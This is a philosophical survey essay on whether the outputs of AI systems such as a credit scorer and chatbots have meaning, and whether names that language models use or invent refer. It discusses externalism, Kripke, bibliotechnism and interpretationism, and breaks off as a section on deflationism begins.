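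The point about convenience is strong, and Alfred would agree with it. The rest of the objection is less persuasive. Not everyone thinks that merely possible cases count, and Papineau's theory is only about what thoughts are in the actual world. Swampman is also a poor test of anything except the role of history. He has a human brain, so if he has thoughts, he presumably has intentions too, and his case can't show whether a theory of reference should require them. SmartCredit has a history but no obvious intentions, so the theory needs something else in place of intention. This raises questions about labels and penalties that don't arise for Swampman.

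### Whose interests count

If the bank's interests help to determine what SmartCredit's output means, the content looks derived.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that interests only help us to choose a theory, and that the facts about training then fix the content, just as people's interests explain why they measure land in hectares but not how many hectares a farm has. This reply would work if everyone's interests led to the same theory. But suppose a regulator is investigating the labellers who marked a whole district as high risk. She wants to know which applicants SmartCredit has learned to treat as the labellers did, so she gains most from reading its output as "high risk or from that district". The bank gains most from reading it as "high risk". One reading can be true of an applicant when the other is false, so they don't just measure the same content on different scales. Either the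 output has two contents, or one interpreter's interests take precedence, and the training record doesn't determine which.

This may not be much of an objection for a credit score. Cappelen and Dever emphasise in the later paper that credit systems are supposed to answer questions people have already formulated in their own terms. A tool that exists to answer the bank's question can reasonably get its content from the bank. The result would be more troubling for a state deep inside the network that no one reads, because it would have no interpreter whose knowledge we could maximise.

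Mścisławski praises the book's argument for externalism but objects that it never explains what content is. In another review, for *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant identifies Cappelen and Dever's essential premise as the claim that neural networks' outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences. Both remarks point to the same gap. Knowledge maximisation can help to choose between "high risk" and a rival reading, but it can't establish that the output has any content, because people also gain knowledge from tree rings, which aren't true or false.

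### Altered stop signs

Near the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever consider the view that AI outputs have no content and are only evidence. On this view, a score of 550 is like a dark cloud. The bank has found that people with low scores often fail to repay, just as people have found that rain often follows dark clouds, and no one needs a theory of meaning in either case.

Cappelen and Dever bring up images altered to fool a network. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier identify it as a different sign, although any driver can still see what it is. If the classifier's output has content, it is false in such a case. If the output is only evidence, it is harder to say what has gone wrong, because a cloud that brings no rain hasn't made a mistake. Cappelen and Dever also argue that a past match between outputs and facts isn't enough to justify relying on a system in new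 cases, because the match might be a coincidence.

Someone who holds the evidence view can answer both points. Stickers make the output bad evidence about the sign, just as a lit match under a thermometer makes its reading bad evidence about the weather. The engineers wanted a device that identifies stop signs, and by that standard this one has failed. We do need a reason to think the correlation will continue in new cases, but we also need one when we treat clouds as evidence, and giving the output a content wouldn't supply it.

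Cappelen and Dever also appeal to explanation. Lucie wants the reasons for the decision, and reasons have content, so if SmartCredit's output has none, it can't give her a reason. But a doctor can explain a diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on an X-ray, and the reason she gives is her own claim about the shadow. The bank could similarly explain its decision by telling Lucie that few people with scores like hers repay their loans. That claim would be a reason for refusing her, and it would be true even if 550 didn't mean anything.

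## A chatbot uses an existing name

SmartCredit outputs a number, and one can reasonably doubt that the number expresses a claim about Lucie. It is harder to doubt that a chatbot makes claims when it writes a sentence such as "Giuseppe Peano taught in Turin", which looks like an ordinary true sentence about an Italian mathematician. It is a true sentence about him only if the name "Peano" refers to him when the chatbot writes it.

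### A machine that talks about apples

Putnam discussed a machine of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), decades before anyone could build one. Turing had proposed judging whether a machine thinks by whether it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Putnam asked whether passing such a test would also show that the machine's words refer to things. His machine talks well about apples but has no senses or limbs. People can say so when they see an apple, and they can go to the shop when they decide to buy some. The machine's talk isn't connected to perception or action in this way, and Putnam concluded that the machine doesn't refer to apples at all.

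He granted that the machine has some connection with apples, since its designers had seen them, but he thought this connection was too weak. The same machine could, by a fantastic coincidence, have existed in a world that never had apples. And if all the apples disappeared tomorrow, it would go on talking about them as before.

Neither point works well against a name like "Peano". Historians still write about Peano, who died in 1932, so referring to him can't require sensitivity to his continued existence. The coincidence doesn't prove much either. An exact double of a historian could have come into being by chance in a world without Peano, as Swampman did, but the actual historian still refers to Peano. Putnam, an externalist, had no reason to deny this.

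Language models also have a closer connection with apples than Putnam's machine did. They learned from human writing, and if apples had never existed, that writing and the models' weights would have been different. Putnam's demand for senses and limbs still stands, but it can't require speakers to have encountered the bearer of each name they use, since people can refer to Peano even though hardly anyone alive can have met him.

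### Luke's text message

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend an externalist answer. They imagine ants whose path in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it, whereas the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' path.

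Luke knows almost nothing. As Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, explains, he got the name from an article that consists of that one false sentence. Like the speakers in Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, he can refer to a man he knows nothing true about. The argument about models then runs roughly as follows:

1. A name refers because of the history that links a community's use of it to its bearer, not because of what the individual speaker believes, has experienced or can recognise.
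2. The text that models learn from consists of words with such histories, not of bare shapes.
3. A model that learns a name from this text belongs, in the relevant sense, to the community that uses the name.
4. So when the model writes "Peano", the name refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen put the conclusion cautiously, and the third premise is the one that most needs defending.

To test the argument, Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. It might write as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, but they think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the second premise is false of that model, since nobody used the words in those trails to talk about anything.

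Ostertag objects that a word's history alone can't fix its reference. Every sample of water that people have ever named contained oxygen, so the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H2O. Something else has to explain why the word refers to the compound. Ostertag considers whether speakers might defer to chemists, who use the word more strictly, but chemists' standards vary too. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept water that would ruin a study of isotopes.

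The objection is sound, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. Whatever made "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen did so long before any model was trained on the word. A child who learns the word doesn't have to fix its reference again, and it isn't clear why a model should have to. Ostertag's other objection, that models may lack the intention Kripke requires of each new speaker, is more serious. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to take part in the community's language, but they admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even that.

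### How training might pass on a name

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to explain how a chatbot can refer with a name without having the intention Kripke requires. He makes his task harder by assuming that models have no mental states, and he asks what Kripke needed the intention for.

He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently. A model easily meets this condition, because it doesn't decide anything. Learning a name requires more, because something must ensure that the new user will go on using it as others have. In people, an intention to refer to whoever the others refer to can do this. It can't be an intention to refer to a particular man, because Luke couldn't say which man that was.

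Koch then argues that the intention is only a means of keeping a name's use continuous. Kripke required it to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, but one can also exclude them by building a system in which they don't occur. According to Koch, training produces such systems because it makes models apply words as their training texts do. He therefore needs three premises: that passing on a name requires continuity with earlier use, that an intention is not the only way to secure continuity, and that training secures it. Cappelen and Dever similarly replaced intention with training for SmartCredit, but that training relied on people's labels, while the training Koch describes uses ordinary text.

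Koch claims only that the names a model uses refer, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone. What a word refers to can differ from what a speaker has in mind. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who points out a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful." She means the wolfhound, although "deerhound" applies to another breed.

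Green doubts Koch's premise that models apply words "in just the same way" as in the texts they learned from. Green argues that models learn from statistics about where words occur, which is probably not how children learn. A person may also have written "red" while looking at a beach ball, which a model without perception can't do. These differences are real, but Koch only needs the words to keep their reference, not the model to acquire or use them as people do. A woman blind from birth, for example, learns and uses "red" differently from sighted people, but her word still refers to red.

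Green also thinks that Koch overlooked intentions that speakers have without being aware of them. Green argues that if a woman had used Obama's name several times and then told us she had never intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him. We probably would, but perhaps only because her answer suggests that she was doing something else with the name, such as testing a microphone. Koch already allows for contrary intentions of that sort.

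Green nevertheless agrees that the names refer. His own argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language, with its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog is barking") knowing only that it is a noun followed by a verb. If the dog is barking, the speaker has said something true without knowing what it means. Dust that settled into the same shape would not contain words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep the usual meanings. This argument also covers words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming a thing.

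But sensitivity to grammar can't be the whole explanation. Another language could have the same grammar as English but different meanings, and a model's grammatical skill would fit that language as well as it fits English. The model's sentences are in English because it learned from English texts. Green therefore still needs a history of use like the one in Koch's argument, although he doesn't need a chain that leads back to a naming.

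### Whether meaning needs an intention

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her hearers understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, since any set of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible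 languages. Even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in London but not in Toronto, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions she is following.

The necessary intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has a concept for each kind of bat, and she intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal is what led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that nothing like this happens in a model:

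- Software first splits the text into tokens, which often aren't words, and this loses information about which units have meaning.
- The model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind.
- The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and it has no means of telling that its numbers stand for words.
- Training only teaches the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs or intentions it has are about tokens.

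The claim about vectors is wrong for current chatbots. "Bat" starts with the same vector each time, but the network then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding words. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. The claim about prediction is an example of the redescription fallacy. The point about proteins resembles Searle's point about the man in the room, and externalists can answer it the same way. Splitting words into tokens needn't matter either, since a telegraph operator sends "Peano" one letter at a time and still transmits the name.

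It remains open whether anything inside a model plays the same role as Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. This condition is weak enough that a network could meet it, but only experiments on models' internal states can establish whether one does.

Ambiguity is a problem for names. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and if a name in a model's output refers to whoever is the main source of the model's information about it, a message that tells one of these men his credit score might be about a famous boxer. Green has a good answer, which is that context can settle who a name refers to. "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes and to the shipping magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. Sometimes nothing will settle the reference, but people's words are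 sometimes indeterminate too. Sita's case suggests that context can't overrule an intention, but context may still settle the reference when there is no intention.

If models' outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs an explanation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that bats can. She takes "bats" to mean the animals because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and false, and so she learns something true. If she pretended the same about an ant trail, she would learn something true only by luck. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot's words came from people who were talking about bats. That makes the chatbot much less like the ants, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot's words have meaning.

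### Words that refer for nobody

As internalists, Baggio and Murphy deny that words' histories connect them to things in the world, even when people use the words. They follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that it is people who refer, not words. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' path give a reader's mind the same material to interpret, but readers suspect that Luke meant something. They argue that neither a model nor its words can refer, because the model has no communicative intentions and lacks the mental systems that connect a person's language with the world.

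Baggio and Murphy also argue that histories of naming could explain only a small part of language. "Democracy" doesn't trace back to an object that someone once named. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and it is hard to say where a chatbot is. This objection fairly limits Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, but it doesn't apply to the name "Peano". Baggio and Murphy start by accepting that the argument is valid for a narrow class of words, although they later deny that any of a model's words can refer.

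They want to keep calling a chatbot's biography of Peano true or false, because the public needs to be able to check what chatbots write. They point out that if "Peano" in the biography referred to nobody, the biography's mistakes would be mistakes only under some reader's interpretation. They therefore suggest that a chatbot's text can be about electrons even if the chatbot can't refer to them, because human language has a word for electrons. That gives Mandelkern and Linzen most of what they wanted. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether to call this relation reference, and whether people's words are any better connected to the world. Baggio and Murphy doubt that either humans or machines achieve the contact with the world that externalists describe.

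### Copying without intending

Other philosophers think that externalists should never have required an intention. In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch defend what they call pure externalism, the view that speakers can share content without deferring to experts or to their community. They think the demand for deference is left over from the descriptive theories that externalists meant to replace, and they argue that several founders of externalism, including Burge, never required deference. Ostertag accepts that if reference doesn't need deference, or if models can have intentions to refer, then nothing in principle stops the models' words from referring. He doubts that either condition holds.

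In *Reference without intentions in large language models*, Pepp (2025) returns to the criticisms of description theories that Kripke and Keith Donnellan made in the 1960s and 1970s. Like Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, Pepp compares a model with a copying device. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is still about pesticides.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, but reply that a copy has meaning only if the original had one and the copying preserved it. A photograph of the ants' path means no more than the path does, and a careless enough copy of Carson's book would lose her meaning. They doubt that training preserves meaning, because it responds only to statistical patterns. To explain why, they imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics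 as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English.

This is true, but a photocopier would also print the same pages from a book in English*, and those pages would mean whatever the English* book meant. So a process can preserve meaning without being sensitive to it. The argument counts against Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but the comparison with copying doesn't depend on that claim.

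A better objection is that models rarely copy whole texts. They write new sentences, and no author is responsible for a new sentence in the way Carson is responsible for a photocopied sentence of hers. But a new sentence can contain existing words. If someone shakes a box of fridge magnets printed with English words, the words are still English and a magnet that reads "Peano" still carries his name, even though nobody has made a claim about him, whatever order the magnets land in. So it takes much less for a name to refer than for someone to assert something with it, and doubts about whether a chatbot can make assertions don't automatically apply to whether its names refer.

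### What the designers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that the names refer but rejects Koch's explanation. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where what Kant meant doesn't affect the count. The comparison is misleading because training, unlike counting, produces a system that goes on to write the words. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence and inconsistent. In one answer in the appendix, ChatGPT attributes to the model's weights the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers, which is close to Koch's view.

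The essay appeals to the designers instead of Koch's chain. A thermostat has no intentions, but its reading of 70.3°F is true if the room is at that temperature, because its makers designed it to display true readings. ChatGPT's designers wanted it to produce true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that nobody had designed or trained would not produce any truths. On this view, the output has meaning without any intention on the model's part, but the meaning is derivative by definition.

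The designers' intention is too general to pick out Peano, and some of them may never have heard of him. They wanted the answers to be true, but an answer has to mean something before it can be true, and their plan doesn't determine what "Peano" means. The people who wrote about Peano determined that. The designers' intentions may explain why the output counts as an answer rather than just plausible text, but the name's reference still has to come from the history that Koch describes.

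### Theories of language in place of theories of thought

In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argued that much of the debate was applying the wrong kind of theory. Philosophers had mostly approached language models with theories of how mental states get their content, rather than theories of how words and utterances do. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, for example, required a model to have internal states that carry information about the world and that have this function because of how training selected them.

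Grindrod thinks that models fail this test, or at least that pretraining doesn't help them pass it. Pretraining rewards predicting words, and a model could learn to do that on an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training on people's feedback could supply the missing function, since people may reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could determine whether a model has content, when pretraining is responsible for most of models' impressive abilities. This isn't a strong argument, because a small step can be decisive, as signing a contract is after months of negotiation.

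His positive proposal doesn't depend on it. We want to know whether a chatbot uses language or merely parrots it, and theories of public language explain what using language involves. They differ importantly from theories of thought because anyone who uses a word relies on a language that already exists. Even if Grice was right that speakers' intentions first gave words their meanings, it doesn't follow that every later speaker needs such an intention whenever she follows the convention.

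One theory Grindrod applies is Evans's account of naming practices. Evans noticed that a name's reference can change even though everyone means to preserve it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Europeans who misunderstood it came to use it for the island. He later distinguished producers from consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the bearer of the name directly, can recognise him and add to what the community knows about him. Consumers pick up that information and use the name without having met him. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but consumers still use the name in the full sense.

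A language model fits the description of a consumer fairly well. It has absorbed a great deal of what people say about Aristotle and can rephrase and expand on it. Even models much weaker than today's could identify the three names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as those of a person, a place and an organisation. But Grindrod has to alter the theory. Evans required a speaker to show that she intends to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several people with the same name she is talking about. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts could settle this, including how the conversation continues.

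Millikan's theory of language needs less alteration. On her view, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and this history gives each new use of the word its function. Indicative sentences, for instance, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. A use can have its function even if no thought lies behind it. A model's "Peano" is part of such a history because the model writes the name as a result of how people have used it, whereas the ants' path is not, since it resembles writing only by accident.

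Grindrod wants to exclude very simple programs, such as one that chooses each word by looking only at the previous word. He argues that a language model has captured the reasons people use a word where they do, whereas the simple program has recorded only shallow patterns. But if the program prints "Peano" after "Giuseppe", it does so because people have often written about Giuseppe Peano, so his name has a history there too. It seems better to accept that the program's words also have their ordinary meanings, even though it strings them together badly and is far less useful than a language model.

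### Whether the meaning is borrowed

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist argument but calls any reference that models have derivative, because they get it only through language. People's dealings with the world shape how they write, and their writing shapes the model's weights. Rhee adds that this kind of link doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, because that depends on how the model organises what it has learned about each.

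For a single name, though, Luke's position is much the same. He too learned "Peano" only through language, and it refers to Peano only because other people used it that way. This is true of every public word. A chatbot's words and a human speaker's words both borrow their meaning from the same community, so it is misleading to contrast the chatbot's borrowed words with the speaker's original thoughts.

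Luke probably also has a thought about Peano, and the chatbot may not. But Luke's thought is about Peano only because of the article he read, so this difference doesn't give him an independent connection with Peano. On Speaks's strict definition, his thought isn't wholly original either. The difference also doesn't affect whether the name in his message refers.

The clearest difference between Luke and a chatbot is in their vocabularies as a whole. Luke is a consumer of the name "Peano", but he is a producer of his sister's name, and he has picked and eaten apples. A model that learns only from text is a consumer of every name it uses. Putnam's demand for senses and limbs is reasonable for a community, because a community made up entirely of consumers could never have started a naming practice, but it doesn't apply to each member. It also needn't exclude machines permanently. If a model with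 a camera in Luke's kitchen learned to recognise his cat, and the family came to rely on its reports of what the cat had been doing, the model would be a producer of the cat's name in much the way they are.

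## A chatbot invents a name

When a chatbot writes "Peano", the name already has a history of human use. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers a name with no such history. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 chose the name "Marion Starlight". It wrote that Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre, although they assume that nothing in the training text used it for him.

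In their other example, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names. The named parts didn't exist until the model produced them. Chatbots do something similar whenever they write a program, name a new function and call it by that name later.

### Language models as printing presses

Lederman and Mahowald use these examples to test a view they call bibliotechnism. It develops Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses. Bibliotechnists add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so a model can only pass on meaning that people have already given to words.

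When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word on her page has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because an agent with beliefs and intentions produced it. The same word in a printed copy has derivative meaning. So does the word on a photocopy, even if the page blew into a faulty machine and nobody meant to copy it.

However, chatbots mostly write new sentences, which aren't copies of an original. To explain how such sentences could still have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from its training text. When it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words together. They then imagine a program that swaps the names in real sentences. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564",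 which is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it. The new sentence inherits its words from human text, and also its structure, which the program reliably preserves.

Grammatical structure isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require models to be sensitive to whether text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, even an entirely new sentence can get all its meaning from people.

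### Where a new name could get its meaning

"Marion Starlight" is hard to explain this way because the training text contains no use of the name for Robespierre that the model could copy. If the name refers to him and bibliotechnism is true, the reference must depend on human intentions in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the feedback that people give during training is critical to whether models' text has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without such feedback also write text that seems meaningful, and they expect that these models could invent names well enough too. That is plausible, because a model fresh from pretraining could continue a story in which the narrator names a puppet, even though it may not follow the instructions of the guessing game.

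The makers' intentions are another possible source of a name's reference. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended every reading to stand for a temperature. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer. A defender could accept that result, since the states of Dennett's coin detector also mean different things when people use it for different purposes. A more serious problem with the thermometer comparison is that a chatbot's makers have no scale that assigns a person to each possible name, whereas a thermometer's makers choose one that assigns a temperature to each possible reading.

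Perhaps the user supplies the meaning, by intending the name to refer to whoever the text best describes. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that generates random prompts and by chance produces their request. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. This judgement is open to doubt because, on their own account, a request produced by chance has no meaning as a whole, so it isn't obvious that the answer to it must have one.

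Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising source of meaning for a bibliotechnist. If meaning depended only on how readers understand a text, though, a sentence the wind wrote in the sand would mean as much as one a person wrote there. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 principle avoids this, because it favours interpretations that give the reader knowledge, and the wind's writing is too random to do that. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, in a way that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog isn't using an English word. They conclude that the reader-based approach needs more work, but they don't rule it out.

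Bibliotechnists could also argue that if a model can inherit words and structure from human text, perhaps it can inherit the practice of introducing names. The training text doesn't contain the new name, but it contains countless examples of people introducing names. Forecasters, for example, name Atlantic storms from lists that a committee draws up years ahead. Nobody on the committee has a particular storm in mind, and a computer could assign the next name, but the name would still refer to the storm because of the rule. English has looser rules of this kind. If a text says "Call the tower on the left Bim", then "Bim" names the tower on the left. Both teams' models would have learned this practice, which doesn't depend on a particular user and which the wind and the frog haven't learned.

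But a naming rule works only if something picks out what the name is for. In the picture, the words "the tower on the left" do that. The text about Starlight is less definite, because most of the details also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Many newer models write working notes before they answer. If GPT-4 had written "use this name for Robespierre" in such notes, the inherited name "Robespierre" would have settled who "Marion Starlight" refers to, but GPT-4 wrote no notes. When a person plays this game, the made-up name refers to whoever she has in mind, so what "Marion Starlight" refers to may depend on whether GPT-4 had anyone in mind.

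### If the model has intentions

On Kripke's theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the name refers to him in the ordinary way, and nobody needs a new theory. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model may well have such intentions if interpretationism is true.

Interpretationism requires that attributing intentions to a system explain its behaviour well. To judge whether it does, Lederman and Mahowald consider how accurate the explanation is, how many situations it covers and how easy it is to use. A complete physical description of a friend would predict a great deal, but it would be no practical help in working out whether she will want more coffee.

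People can be wrong about which explanation of a system's behavior is good. Someone who talks to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might conclude that it has beliefs, but the hypothesis that it looks up stock replies predicts its mistakes better. We have no comparably simple explanation for language models. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then writes that Lu teaches students and reads French. The model's weights explain this in principle, but it is much easier to predict if we say the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes things up. If it writes, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

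This solution doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence. Many philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to spiders and fish, and Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that language models are conscious.

Interpretationism also suggests a test that they don't report. One could return to the same point in the conversation many times and ask for more hints. If the model always wrote that Starlight came from Arras and that people called him "the Incorruptible", we could predict its answers well by assuming it meant Robespierre. If it gave details of Saint-Just's life half the time, we should say that it hadn't yet picked anyone.

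Some evidence suggests that models can consistently use a new name that people supply. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) taught models that process both images and text made-up names for pictured objects. The models used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones, which already had a name. When the researchers altered an object, models that had adopted its new name tended to keep using it, though less often when the object looked less like the original. An interpretationist can count this as modest evidence that the models have beliefs about what things are called, but it doesn't show that a model can intend to introduce a name.

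### Without interpretationism

Someone can reject interpretationism and still think that models have intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, look for beliefs and desires in models' internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Lederman and Mahowald, anyone who denies that models have intentions must either explain how a name can be introduced without an intention or deny that the new names refer.

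They have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who holds that most of what a chatbot writes has derivative meaning but that its invented names refer to nothing. The problem with this view is clearest in the picture example. If a chatbot names a tower "Bim" and writes that Bim has three windows, a reader can check by counting them. But if "Bim" doesn't refer to the tower, the sentence isn't true even if the tower has three windows.

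Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats all conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, so he doesn't need to single out new names. Another proposal is that a model's text means something only in the way that smoke means fire. Lederman and Mahowald reasonably ask what the text would be a sign of, which is especially hard to say when it is a name for something the model has just made up.

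The practice of naming, together with the description in the text, seems enough to settle what "Bim" refers to. Someone who rejects interpretationism can say that the reference of "Marion Starlight" is unsettled unless something inside the model settles it. Lederman and Mahowald think that invented names should make us more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. The increase should be only slight, because "Marion Starlight", the name that most needs an intention to explain its reference, is also the one whose reference is least certain.

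### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models have beliefs and intentions without relying on interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They think anyone can observe that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and tells the user that it is Paris. From there, they use familiar connections between mental states. Anyone who reliably answers questions about a topic knows something about it, and anyone who knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, though they set consciousness aside.

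This reverses their 2021 method in *Making AI Intelligible*, which was to adapt theories of reference and then ask what those theories implied about SmartCredit. They now reject starting with whether a model meets a theory's conditions for meaning: "We no longer think that's the way to approach these issues." A biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. They are surer that ChatGPT can talk about Paris than of any theory of reference, so they treat its ability as evidence that a good theory has to explain, and they think it supports externalism. The new method suits chatbots much better than SmartCredit, because nobody can simply see that the number 550 is a claim about Lucie.

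Cappelen and Dever say that people detect minds with a success rate well over 99%. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks, and ELIZA fooled people only briefly. Cappelen and Dever claim that good answers are strong evidence of understanding, not that they are all there is to it. Similarly, finding Jones with a knife beside a corpse is strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't clear him. They think the Chinese room shows at most that good answers could be misleading, which we already knew.

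The comparison with Jones also shows how evidence can weaken. If we learn that a crew is shooting a film in the street, the knife is much weaker evidence. Similarly, we know that engineers trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect a successful model to answer fluently whether or not it understands its answers. Our record with refrigerators is little help, because refrigerators don't talk. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so we have had little practice in telling talkers with minds from talkers without them. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we detect people rather than minds. They point out that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with bodies very different from ours. But fiction writers present those creatures as having thoughts, so readers don't have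 to detect the thoughts themselves.

Critics often say that a model can't think because it lacks some necessary feature. Cappelen and Dever reply either that the feature isn't necessary or that the model has it. Sometimes they argue that the model must have the feature because it does something that requires it. If Smith has confessed to a shooting, and someone objects that the shooter must have had a gun, we should conclude that Smith had one. Similarly, if answering questions requires understanding them, and ChatGPT answers questions, then it understands them. This reasoning is legitimate, but it is only as strong as the evidence that ChatGPT really answers questions.

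They use both replies when critics say that ChatGPT lacks intrinsic intentionality. Their example is Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. She became able to think about quark colours by learning the words, so her belief seems to get its content from her language. Even the beliefs she forms by seeing depend on how evolution shaped her senses. If content with such outside origins is derived, then people have beliefs with derived content, and a model doesn't need intrinsic content to have beliefs either. If Alex's content is intrinsic anyway, an externalist can argue in the same way that ChatGPT's is too. The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that relying on a community's language separates models from people. It doesn't show that ChatGPT has beliefs.

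Someone might say instead that Alex's content is her own because she can decide to use a word in a new sense. Cappelen and Dever answer that models can do this too when asked. "Marion Starlight" looks like a good example, since no community had given the name that use, but it supports their answer only if GPT-4 chose what the name would refer to and didn't just produce text that looks as if it had.

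### Can training explain the mind away?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of arguing that models' apparently intelligent behaviour isn't good evidence of a mind. One is to point to the models' failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. Critics draw a similar conclusion when a model solves a problem but fails after a trivial change in the wording.

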